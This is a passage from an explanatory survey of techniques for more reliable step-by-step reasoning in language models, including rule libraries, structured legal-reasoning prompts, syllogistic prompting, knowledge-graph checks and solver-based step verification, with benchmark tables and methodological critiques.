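| Kinship | GPT-3.5 | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Number bases | GPT-4 | 57.4% | 78.4% | same |
| Number bases | GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| List puzzles, every answer right | GPT-4 | 46.0% | 56.2% | same |
| List puzzles, every answer right | GPT-3.5 | 15.2% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

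The kinship scores average accuracy across nine question lengths, giving each length equal weight, although only eight of the 200 test questions had two hops. GPT-4 went from answering four of those eight correctly to answering all of them, which accounts for 5.6 of the 13.7 points gained. If every question counts equally, it went from 101 correct answers to 123, a gain of 11 points.

GPT-3.5's gain on number bases was small overall and also varied widely by base. Its average score rose by about 8 points in base 16 and 10 in base 11, but fell by about 8 in base 9. Better rules from GPT-4 didn't help overall, because GPT-3.5 tended to keep using decimal sums even when the correct ones were in the prompt. But when a separate prompt handled each lookup, GPT-4's rules raised GPT-3.5's score from 20.5% to 32.2%.

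The rules also carried over from CLUTRR's bare lists of relations to its written stories, but only for the stronger model. GPT-4's score on the stories rose from 48.7% to 59.1%, while GPT-3.5's barely changed, from 16.0% to 16.3%, because many of its mistakes had other causes.

All these comparisons use a single chain as the baseline. The library makes the prompt longer, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among several chains that used the same total computation. They also report only one score per setting, so the results can't show whether the library made answers vary less from run to run.

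### Why it worked

The gains depend on the content of the rules. To test whether a long list of kinship statements was just showing the model what kind of answer to give, the researchers kept the rules but replaced their conclusions with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.9% on kinship and 23.7% on number bases, far below its scores with no library, so the model follows the rules even when they are wrong. A false rule that gets past the filter could therefore lead the model to the same wrong answer on every run that needs the rule.

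Zhu and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions from each test. The figures for kinship with a library add up to only 97:

| Outcome | Kinship, no library | Kinship, library | Base 16, no library | Base 16, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 57 | 73 | 93 |
| Wrong, with at least one false rule | 34 | 22 | 22 | 3 |
| Wrong because of a failed lookup | – | 14 | – | 0 |
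| Wrong for another reason | 18 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

False rules almost disappeared in base-16 addition, but many remained in the kinship problems, where failed lookups caused another 14 wrong answers. Base-16 rules may be easier to look up because two digits and a carry match exactly one entry, while family relations can combine in more than one way.

About half of the gain came from how the library was arranged. An unsorted list raised GPT-4's kinship score by 6.5 points, and the same rules sorted under two levels of tags raised it by 13.7. On the number-base task, the gains were 9.8 and 21.0 points. Someone has to design the groups, so the method is not fully automatic.

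A clear improvement took about 500 practice questions for kinship and base-11 addition, and about 100 for base-16 and base-9 addition. Induction found more than 85% of the addition rules in each base.

### Two conditions for success

The researchers give two conditions for a substantial gain. First, a moderately small set of rules, at most about 500 in their experiments, must be enough for most questions. Addition in base 16 is near that limit because it takes 512 rules, two for each of the 256 pairs of digits, one with a carry and one without. No such set exists for tasks like judging whether one ordinary sentence implies another.

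Newer models accept much longer prompts, but they still have to find the right rule. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tests whether models can select a few relevant rules from a large shared collection and apply them over several steps. It also trains a model to write a special search token during its reasoning, which directs the model's attention to the rules needed for the current step.

The other condition is that the model must already get at least about 20% of the practice questions right. Otherwise, correct rules rarely appear in chains with correct answers, so the filter has few of them to keep. The 20% threshold is only a rough guide. GPT-3.5 got 5.6% of two-digit sums right in base 11 and improved with the library, but it got 25% right in base 9 and did worse with the library. Zhu and colleagues also exclude tasks that need planning, such as the proofs in PrOntoQA.

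### Kinship rules with newer models

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, returned to CLUTRR with newer models and a more formal way of learning rules. They used inferences from correctly answered practice stories as positive examples and those from wrongly answered ones as negative examples. From these, Popper, a program that searches for logical rules consistent with such examples, built a table of rules, each giving the relation that two others combine to form. When a model writes a new chain, another program compares each inference with the table, corrects the first one that conflicts and has the model rewrite the rest.

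| Model | 2–3 hops, one chain | 2–3 hops, with repair | 8–10 hops, one chain | 8–10 hops, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% | 70.4% | 18.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57.0% | 73.2% | 19.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 89.6% | 56.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 92.6% | 59.9% | 75.1% |

The two strongest models gained about 3 points on short stories and about 15 on long ones. Chen and Ma checked the table against CLUTRR's own and added any missing entries, so these gains show what a complete table can do, not how well the rules were learned. The repaired chains also used extra calls to the model, and the comparison doesn't include a vote.

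A better model can matter more than a set of good rules. According to scores collected in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), GPT-4o got at most 61.9% of one set of CLUTRR stories right without hand-written rules, and 67.7% when a solver applied experts' rules to the facts GPT-4o had extracted. GPT-5 scored 73.2% when asked directly.

### Rules about how to proceed

Many newer methods use "rule" more loosely to mean advice on what to do. In one example from *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model had to find the maternal grandfather of a medieval prince. It queried a genealogy tool for "maternal grandfather" and got no data. The rule learned from this failure is to find the intermediate relatives first, in this case the mother and then her father. Such a rule helps the model choose its next step, which a rule like "a brother's son is a nephew" can't do, but it doesn't entail a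 conclusion.

Gao and colleagues learn only from failures. A model compares a failed run with the correct one and proposes an if–then rule, which stays only if it improves the result on the same question. The program then shortens the library by dropping rules or making them more general, whenever this lowers a total cost. If there are n failures and the library corrects k of them, the cost is

α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k / n) + (n − k) ln((n − k) / n)]

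where α sets the price of length. Suppose the library corrects 80 of 100 failures, and α is 0.3. Dropping a rule of length 5 saves 1.5. If the library then corrects only 79, the second part of the cost rises by about 1.4, so the rule goes. If it corrects only 78, the rise is about 2.7, and the rule stays.

The formula is flawed because its second part is highest when the library corrects exactly half of the failures. Below that point, a library scores better if it corrects fewer of them. Gao and colleagues say that in practice the program never drifts towards correcting nothing, because it starts with a library that already performs well.

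With these rules, the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 26.5% to 31.1% on ToolHop, a test of multi-step tool use. On questions with tools it hadn't practised on, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 43.1%. These test sets had only 70 and 51 questions. Cutting the library from 72 rules to 67 also helped, raising accuracy on the first set from 27.6% to 31.1%. Having a model merge the rules instead gave 27.5%.

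Llama's rules also helped stronger models. Across two tests and three other models, they raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.2 points in five of the six cases. The exception was GPT-4o on ToolHop, where accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

### Skills and playbooks

Other methods store longer pieces of advice, commonly as skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that skills distilled from earlier attempts raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning and planning tasks from 51.8% to 74.4%. Retrieving the earlier attempts word for word, with the same budget for attempts, raised it only to 60.6%. Stronger models tend to gain less. On one group of tasks in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills added 14.2 points for the small Gemma 4 E4B and 3.1 for GPT-5.4.

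Models can perform worse when they follow instructions they wrote themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), models wrote skills in one session and used them in a new one. Their accuracy was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Yet *Managing Procedural Memory* found that model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones, so the difference doesn't depend only on who wrote the skills.

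Checking may be part of the explanation. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a strong model attempts each task, and a program writes skills only from runs that passed verification. The skills raised weaker models' success rates, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. *Memory as Belief* (2026) shows a model several attempts at the same question, labelled as successes or failures, and asks for reusable rules. If every attempt failed, the model may record only a warning or a check, because there is no successful method to copy. Both approaches use known results to decide what to keep, as Zhu and colleagues did.

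A rule that passes these checks can still be wrong for another kind of task. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) collects strategies in a playbook that grows with experience. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different groups of tasks and requires evidence from several groups before a rule applies to all of them. Methods built for finding rules may also be more reliable. In text games with hidden rules, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) compared ACE with a method that revises a proposed rule after each counterexample. The revision method was more reliable across GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B.

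Most of these methods leave the model to interpret each rule, so its output can still vary. In *RuleChef* (2026), a model instead writes rules that a program can run, such as text patterns, and revises those with low success rates. The model answers a new question only if no rule applies and the developer has allowed this fallback. When a fixed rule applies, the result doesn't depend on sampling, although the rule can be wrong. This approach suits tasks such as extracting dates or names from text better than open-ended reasoning.

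### When chaining learned rules stays sound

A rule that is right 90% of the time may be useful on its own, but a conclusion that depends on several such rules is less certain. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) proposes a way to give guarantees for such conclusions. It builds on Robust Logic, a system Valiant introduced in 2000 for reasoning with rules learned from examples.

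Robust Logic represents a text as a scene, a list of objects and the relations among them. A learned rule says when a relation holds and when it doesn't. "A brother's son is a nephew" is therefore not enough, because a sister's son is also a nephew. The rule has to cover all the common ways of being one:

z is a son of x's brother, or a son of x's sister, or … ≈ z is x's nephew

The sign ≈ means that the two sides agree in most scenes. The program chains rules by applying one, adding its conclusion to the scene, and then applying the next rule to the enlarged scene.

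Valiant gives the example of rules with 90% accuracy supporting a guarantee of, say, 80% for the chained conclusion. A simple calculation gives that figure for two rules. If each is wrong at most 10% of the time, at least one of them is wrong at most 20% of the time. In general, with m rules that are each wrong with probability at most ε,

P(conclusion is right) ≥ 1 − mε

Unlike the formula pⁿ, this bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, but it weakens quickly as the number of rules grows. Ten rules that are each 90% accurate give a lower bound of zero. To guarantee at least an 80% chance that all nine inferences in a ten-hop kinship question are correct, each rule can be wrong at most 2.2% of the time.

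The guarantee also assumes that each rule stays as accurate on scenes changed by earlier rules as it was on the scenes it was learned from. Suppose the rule "a grandmother's daughter is an aunt" is right in 90% of the training scenes. An earlier rule then identifies new grandmothers, mostly in families where the only daughter is the mother. The rule about aunts will now usually be wrong, so its 90% accuracy in training is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right.

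Valiant's new contribution is a way to make such rules practical for language models to learn. Before training, a program tags the text to make relations explicit. For "Ben is Ann's brother", it would tag Ben as being a brother and Ann as having one. A rule about two relations then becomes a pattern of four tags, and a computer can learn patterns of a fixed size in a reasonable time.

The tags don't record who is related to whom. If the text also says that Tom is Eve's brother, two people are tagged as brothers and two as having a brother, but nothing shows which brother is whose. Valiant's formal result therefore covers only scenes where no relation repeats, and kinship problems often repeat relations. He expects a trained model to do better than the formula suggests, and notes that the system could decline to predict where relations repeat. In an earlier small-scale experiment, Robust Logic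 improved the prediction of missing words, but the new tagging scheme has no experimental results yet.

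## Prompts that make each step name its rule

Some questions, including many legal ones, state the rule that applies. The model doesn't need to recall the rule or look it up, but it can still misapply it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier models failed on legal rules with several parts even when the prompt contained the full legislation, and traces the failures to how the parts fit together. One remedy is a prompt that gives the reasoning a fixed form, in which the model must write out each part of the rule before it reaches a verdict. The model fills in the form itself, and usually no other program checks what it writes.

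### One legal rule, taken apart

*Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt modelled on how lawyers apply a rule. Its main example is personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over the person being sued. In simplified form, a state's courts have this authority if the defendant lives in the state, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises out of those contacts.

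Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a job in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who is from Texas. She sues him in Oregon. Does the court have jurisdiction? With Chain of Logic, GPT-3.5 took these steps:

1. It started from a prompt that labelled the rule, the facts and the issue.
2. It split the rule into three elements: the defendant lives in the state (A), has sufficient contacts with it (B), and faces a claim that arises out of those contacts (C).
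3. It wrote the expression that joins them: A or (B and C).
4. It turned each element into a question and answered it from the facts. A is false, because Dustin lives in Arizona. B is true, because he repairs computers in Oregon. C is true, because the crash happened in Oregon.
5. It put the answers into the expression: false or (true and true).
6. It worked out the result, which is true. The Oregon court has jurisdiction.

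The model does all this in one reply, after seeing one worked example about a different rule.

A free-form chain might contain only "Dustin lives in Arizona, so an Oregon court has no authority over him", which checks A but skips the other basis for jurisdiction. Servantez and colleagues found a similar omission with self-ask, a method in which the model poses its own intermediate questions. GPT-4 asked about two of the three elements but not about contacts. It correctly found that the defendant lived in the state, which is enough for jurisdiction, but still gave the wrong verdict.

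In Dustin's case, plain chain of thought led GPT-3.5 to the opposite verdict for another reason. Its output treated the crash as unrelated to his repair business, which makes C, and so the whole expression, false. With Chain of Logic, the model marked C true, but its reason was weak, since the contacts it had just cited were repair jobs and the crash happened on the way to a job in another state. Chain of Logic makes it easy to see that the verdict depends on C, but it doesn't determine whether C is true or ensure that the model gives the same answer for C on every run.

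### What Chain of Logic gained

The tests used three rules from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. There were 50 questions on personal jurisdiction and 1,800 on diversity jurisdiction, which decides when a federal court may hear a dispute under state law. Another 54 asked whether a loan agreement contained a J.Crew blocker, a clause that restricts transfers of intellectual property to subsidiaries. These are the average accuracies, with equal weight for each rule:

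| Model | Question alone | Chain of thought | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.2% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 46.4% | 63.1% |

The gain over chain of thought ranges from 2.8 to 16.9 points, but chain of thought was a weak baseline here, since all four models did better with the question alone. Compared with the question alone, GPT-3.5 gained 10.7 points and the others gained at most 2.3.

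Chain of Logic helped GPT-3.5 most on the diversity jurisdiction questions that required adding up several claims to check whether the dispute involved more than $75,000. On one set of these, the model scored 36 points higher with Chain of Logic than with the question alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the addition a separate step.

On the loan clauses, GPT-4 got 50 of 54 right with Chain of Logic, 52 with chain of thought and all 54 with the question alone. The wording of the rule may partly explain the errors. Under the rule, a J.Crew blocker "typically includes" two provisions joined by "and", but the paper's description of the task counts either one. A model that writes the expression literally, as A and B, would reject a clause with only one of them.

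GPT-3.5 scored 14.8 points lower when the prompt left out the logical expression and 12.9 points lower when it left out the split into elements. Servantez and colleagues report these drops for the personal-jurisdiction test, but that test has 50 questions, so every difference should be a multiple of 2 points. Most of the published drops fit a test with 54 questions, the number of loan clauses, so it is unclear which rule they apply to.

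These models are long out of date. A prescribed form can also worsen a reasoning model's performance. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), human-designed legal reasoning prompts helped most general models, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, lost 33.8 points on a quality score assigned by another language model.

### A general rule and a particular fact

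Chain of Logic needs a rule in the prompt, but SR-FoT has the model state one itself as part of a syllogism. A syllogism combines a general statement (the major premise) with a particular one (the minor premise) to reach a conclusion. For Carl, the major premise would be "a brother's son is a nephew" and the minor premise "Carl is the son of Ann's brother".

*SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses five prompts. The model explains the original question, proposes a major premise, writes a question about the fact it needs to apply that premise, answers that question, and draws the conclusion. Each prompt includes only the information needed for that step. For example, the model doesn't see the original question when it looks for the fact, because the original question might distract it.

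In one test question, the model had to say which of "bib", "job" and "sob" doesn't rhyme with the others. With plain chain of thought, it decided that "bib" and "sob" rhyme because both end in "b", and chose "job". With SR-FoT, it first wrote that rhyming words typically share their final vowel and consonant sounds, then correctly found that "bib" ends differently.

The researchers tested three models on school science questions (ScienceQA), questions that need several unstated steps (StrategyQA) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). Each cell gives the accuracy with chain of thought, then with SR-FoT:

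| Model | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9% → 87.4% | 91.3% → 92.1% | 79.4% → 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 88.6% → 91.8% | 91.8% → 93.2% | 86.0% → 87.3% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 87.1% → 88.7% | 91.0% → 91.9% | 83.0% → 84.6% |

The average gain is 1.5 points, but it requires five calls to the model instead of one. Compared with a vote among ten plain chains, SR-FoT used half as many calls and was more accurate in five of the nine cases, less accurate in three and equally accurate in one.

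It isn't clear how much the separate prompts matter. For a version that does everything in one prompt, the paper gives DeepSeek-V2's accuracy on ScienceQA as 87.7% in one table and 89.8% in another. Plain chain of thought scored 88.6%, between the two.

Wan and colleagues also read 150 of GPT-3.5's answers for each method. Every step was sound in 135 of the SR-FoT answers and 122 of the plain chain-of-thought answers. They then sorted 150 wrong SR-FoT answers by cause. The error was in the major premise in 38, in the minor premise or the question that led to it in 71, and in the final inference in 41. So more than a quarter of the failures came at the last step, where the model only had to combine the two premises.

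### Symbols for rules and known facts

A syllogism has room for one rule, while a logic puzzle may need a long series of them. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number every sentence of the puzzle as a rule and have the model keep a running list of known facts, called KB for "knowledge base". In this style, the inference about Carl might look like this:

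```
Rule1: Ben is Ann's brother.
Rule2: Carl is Ben's son.
Rule3: A brother's son is a nephew.

KB = {Ben is Ann's brother, Carl is Ben's son}
=> F(KB(Ben is Ann's brother, Carl is Ben's son), Rule3)
=> Carl is Ann's nephew
KB = {Ben is Ann's brother, Carl is Ben's son, Carl is Ann's nephew}
=> Validate(Question = Carl is Ann's nephew) = True
```

F stands for one inference. It looks like computer code, but the model writes every line as ordinary text in a single reply. The code is never executed, and the model can still apply Rule3 wrongly.

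The worked examples in the prompt also demonstrate a search method that covers all the facts at one level before going deeper and never adds the same fact twice. This is meant to prevent loops like the one in the chain about Alex, where the model followed real rules back to its starting point.

In this table, each cell gives the accuracy with chain of thought, then with the symbols. Nguyen and colleagues took GPT-4's chain-of-thought scores from an earlier paper:

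| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8% → 68.7% | 74.0% → 89.0% | 58.0% → 59.3% | 56.9% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% → 78.7% | 95.8% → 97.2% | 72.7% → 77.3% | 66.7% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 77.0% | 97.2% → 97.8% | 81.7% → 86.3% | 74.0% → 65.2% |
| GPT-4 | 67.4% → 77.1% | 91.0% → 100% | 73.3% → 86.3% | 67.7% → 74.5% |

The open models gained most on ProofWriter, where the right answer can be "uncertain". With plain chain-of-thought prompting, models often labeled uncertain statements true or false. Qwen3 8B made this mistake less often with the symbols.

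The exception is FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems about the real world, on which all three open models did worse with the symbols. Two of them answered only two fewer of the 204 questions correctly, but Qwen3 14B answered 18 fewer. Nguyen and colleagues explain that plain chains include outside knowledge, for example that the tennis player Djokovic is famous, while the symbolic chains use only the stated rules. Some of the correct answers from plain chains may therefore depend on premises not stated in the problem.

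### Entities, properties and the rule

Real documents seldom state their facts as neatly as a logic puzzle does, so *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) adds a stage for extracting them. The test case is hearsay, an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true.

In one example, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked if he had. The model first identifies the entities: the issue, the statement (the smile and nod) and the assertion (that Martin punched James). It then finds that the nod is a statement, took place out of court, makes the assertion, bears on the issue, and is used to prove the assertion true. The rule requires all of these properties, so the evidence is hearsay.

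In the full method, a solver applies the rule. The researchers also tested a version in which the model does so itself. They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "hearsay" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of real hearsay that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model applied the rule itself, F1 was higher than with chain of thought for four of six models. It rose most for o3-mini, from 0.658 to 0.784, and fell for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average accuracy across the six fell slightly, from 77.5% to 76.8%.

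Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, and two more tasks. This time, when the model applied the rule itself, average F1 was lower with the form (70.1%) than with chain of thought (74.1%). Nearly all of the drop came from one task, deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical trial's entry criteria, where F1 was 54.5% against 66.0%. The main property in that task is the same as the original question, so the model answers it twice, once as a property and again as a verdict, and may contradict itself. When a solver applied the rule, average F1 across the three tasks was 79.8%.

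### A teacher that knows the answer

In *Rule-Guided Feedback*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write roughly ten rules for each task, such as "the move must be legal". One copy of the model, the Performer, proposed an answer, and a second copy, the Teacher, checked whether it was valid and identified any rule it broke. The Performer had up to five turns.

| Task | Chain of thought | Rule-Guided Feedback |
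|---|---|---|
| Find a chess move that gives checkmate | 32.8% | 62.6% |
| Answer questions about a table of penguins | 73.6% | 97.1% |
| Write a sonnet | 71.2% | 89.4% |
| Solve school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Answer yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 82.1% | 94.9% |

We can learn little about the rules from these gains, because the Teacher's prompt contains the correct answer for every task except the sonnets. The Teacher is not allowed to reveal it, but a Performer that is told "invalid" after answering "yes" can switch to "no". In one published dialogue about four penguins, the Performer answers Vincent, then Gwen, and finally Louis, which is correct. With chain of thought, the model got only one attempt and no such hints. For the sonnets, a separate program checked the rhymes and counted the syllables.

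### Whether the answers become steadier

The papers on these five methods do not report how much results vary between runs. Diallo and colleagues averaged three runs but did not publish the spread. The other papers report accuracy or F1 without repeated-run figures, mostly at temperature 0 or with greedy decoding, which does not guarantee stable answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated identical questions from a set of 500 based on real cases. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes gave different answers about which party should win, even at temperature 0.

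Voting among ten SR-FoT answers raised DeepSeek-V2's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the test. The answers must still have varied, since voting can't help if they are all the same. Plain chains gained only 0 to 1.4 points from voting, but this doesn't prove that they varied less, because the gain also depends on how the errors are spread.

With few runs, a prompt can average higher by chance. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, running each prompt three times. Single runs varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a three-run average has a standard error of about 3. The 17 averages ranged from 36% to 54%, a spread of 18 points. If all the prompts had been equally good, chance alone would typically have produced a spread of about 10. Minimal prompts did about as well as several of the structured ones. The standard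 deviation is pooled over all 17 prompts, so it can't be used to tell whether structured prompts gave steadier results.

The best direct evidence comes from a related method that fixes the form of the intermediate results but does not name a rule at each step. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent. Several causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) usually fit the same list, and the claim has to hold in all of them.

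The model first fills in a form that records which variables are linked, which arrows are certain and which could point either way. It then gets the form back and answers. Software makes the model keep to the form's fields but doesn't check whether the entries are true. In the comparison condition, the model got detailed instructions for the same analysis but reasoned in free text. Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,162 questions three times under each condition, with a different random seed each time:

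| | Free text | Fixed form |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Standard deviation of F1 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Mean accuracy | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Questions whose answer changed between runs | 111 | 48 |

With only three runs, the difference between the standard deviations could easily be due to chance. The number of changed answers is better evidence because it draws on over a thousand questions. A more accurate model has less room to vary, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because changed answers fell by 57% while errors fell by only 35%.

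With the fixed form, the model still got between 17 and 32 questions wrong in all three runs. The runs contained 146 errors. The 48 questions whose answers changed were each wrong in one or two runs, so they account for between 48 and 96 of those errors. The rest must come from questions the model got wrong every time.

Structured wording alone did not produce the gain in F1. A newer Qwen model that got the structured instructions but didn't have to fill in the form scored 74.5%, compared with 75.9% for free text. An extra turn of free-text analysis lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73.0% to 67.6%. Sun and colleagues ran these controls only once, so it is unknown which part of the method made the answers steadier.

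The fixed form also failed on the kinship problems in CLUTRR. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 17.8% and 22.2% when they recorded the family as a graph, but 70.6% and 55.0% when they wrote their analysis as free text. Accuracy reached only 34% even with correct graphs, which supply the facts about a family but leave the model to combine them.

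## Checking each step against facts and logic

A model that fills in a form correctly can still enter a false fact or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Catching such mistakes requires a check from outside the chain. For the step about Carl, a checker would need some record of the family to verify that Ben is Ann's brother, but only logic to verify that the stated facts and rule entail "nephew".

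### Evidence that a program can look up

In *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 models list their evidence as triples before explaining an answer. A triple is a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ben, brother of, Ann). Knowledge bases such as Wikidata store millions of facts in this form. A collection of triples is also called a knowledge graph because the relations link people and things into a network.

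One test question asks whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible. With plain chain of thought, the model wrote that White, who plays basketball, is most likely a hockey player, and it got the answer wrong. A program can't easily check a claim like this in the middle of a sentence, but it can look up the claim when it is written as the triple (Derrick White, is a, hockey player).

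The check works like this:

1. A program searches the knowledge base for each triple. A triple that is there scores 1.
2. A missing triple may still be true, because no knowledge base is complete. A second program, trained on the knowledge base, estimates how well the triple fits the facts already in it.
3. A third program measures how similar the model's explanation is to the question, triples and answer put together.
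4. The reliability score is the average of the mean triple score and the similarity.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the program adds correct triples from the knowledge base to the prompt, and the model tries again.

For example, three triples that score 1, 1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.7. If the similarity is 0.8, the reliability is 0.75.

Two parts of the score are questionable. The published formula for missing triples measures the distance from a perfect fit, so a less plausible triple would score higher. The program presumably reverses this. Similarity is also a poor test of reasoning, since an explanation that ends in "cousin" has nearly the same words as one that ends in "nephew".

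On six tests of common sense and factual knowledge, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.0% with plain chains, 77.3% with triples and 78.4% with triples and the check. A vote among ten plain chains reached 77.8%. The check's share of the gain is hard to isolate because the retries also give the model correct facts. On a task of joining the last letters of words, triples lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 63.1%.

When the researchers replaced all the triples in the worked examples with random ones, accuracy fell only slightly, so the examples seem mainly to teach the format. Random rules in a rule library reduced accuracy far more, because the model had to apply those rules to the question.

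Looking facts up also works only if someone has recorded them. Wang and colleagues found no suitable knowledge base for arithmetic, so they skipped the fact check for those problems. Wikidata is unlikely to have facts about Ann's family either.

### Checking against the documents in hand

Many questions come with sources, such as search results. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks each reasoning step against them. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. A good chain has two triples, perhaps (the film, directed by, Maria) and (Maria, born in, Lisbon). A separate model, the verifier, checks each triple before the model writing the chain goes on to the next.

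The verifier checks for steps that loop or don't connect, names and relations that don't appear in the documents, wrong relations (such as a producer instead of a director), and a wrong final answer. When it finds an error, it describes the problem and suggests a correction. The first model can then retry up to three times.

These are average accuracies on three sets of questions that require combining several documents:

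| Model that answers | No check | Checks its own steps | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.0% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.0% |

Self-checking made the results worse on average. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models through Logic* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, in which the model argues for and against each of its steps and keeps the more convincing side. On school word problems, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 33.8% to 37.6%, but the accuracy of the 7-billion version barely changed.

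Some of the gain from the separate verifier may come from something other than checking. Kwon and colleagues trained it on material from the same three question sets, using feedback written by a larger model. The five open models had started between 67% and 81%, and with the verifier's help they all scored between 84% and 86%. The researchers credit step-by-step verification for this convergence, but it could also occur if the verifier's suggestions supplied much of the answer. For Gemma 3 12B, suggestions alone gave 85.5% and descriptions of the error alone gave 81.9%.

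The two stronger models answered only 300 questions each, so their gains amount to 9 and 10 extra correct answers. The researchers also excluded the 3% to 14% of questions in the original sets for which their program found no supported path from the documents to the answer.

A verifier can also detect that a document is missing. When Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary document per question, accuracy was 44.9%. Accuracy rose to 85.8% after they trained the verifier to write a search query when a document was missing.

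A reasoning step can cite a fact correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. At a 2025 workshop, teams had to split chains of thought into statements, match each statement with its evidence and judge whether the evidence entailed it. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without extra training. It scored 75.3% for extracting a problem's conditions, 33.0% for finding the statements in a chain, 13.9% for also matching the evidence and 7.8% for also giving the right verdict. Most of the loss came before the model had to judge entailment, although Li and colleagues blame weak logic. Checking a step's logic therefore requires first identifying what the step claims and what evidence it relies on.

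### How VeriCoT checks a step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, divide this work between a language model and a solver. The model translates each step into formal logic. The solver, a widely used program called Z3, compares the result with a list of established statements, which is empty at the start. Each step goes through up to four stages:

1. The model translates the step. If it still can't after several attempts, the step is untranslatable.
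2. Z3 tests whether the step and the established statements can all be true together. If they can't, the step is a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the step could be false while the established statements are true. If it couldn't, they entail the step, which joins the list.
4. If the step is neither contradicted nor entailed, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. The program discards any that conflict with the list and repeats the entailment test with the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, it is unsupported, or "ungrounded" in the paper's terms.

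A language model can then judge the added premises. It checks that a premise attributed to the document has a basis there, and that a commonsense premise is acceptable.

VeriCoT recovers the rule that the free-form sentence about Carl left out. Once the list contains "Ben is Ann's brother" and "Carl is Ben's son", Z3 finds that Carl could be Ann's nephew but doesn't have to be, because the list doesn't define "nephew". The model then adds "a brother's son is a nephew", and the step follows.

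### A benefits claim in four steps

The main example in the paper by Feng and colleagues is about Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to the source document, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Does Charlie qualify in 2023? The chain has four steps, shown here with simplified formulas:

| Step | Formula | Added premise | Source of the premise |
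|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005; LivesWith(Charlie, Bob); Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The same statement | Question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
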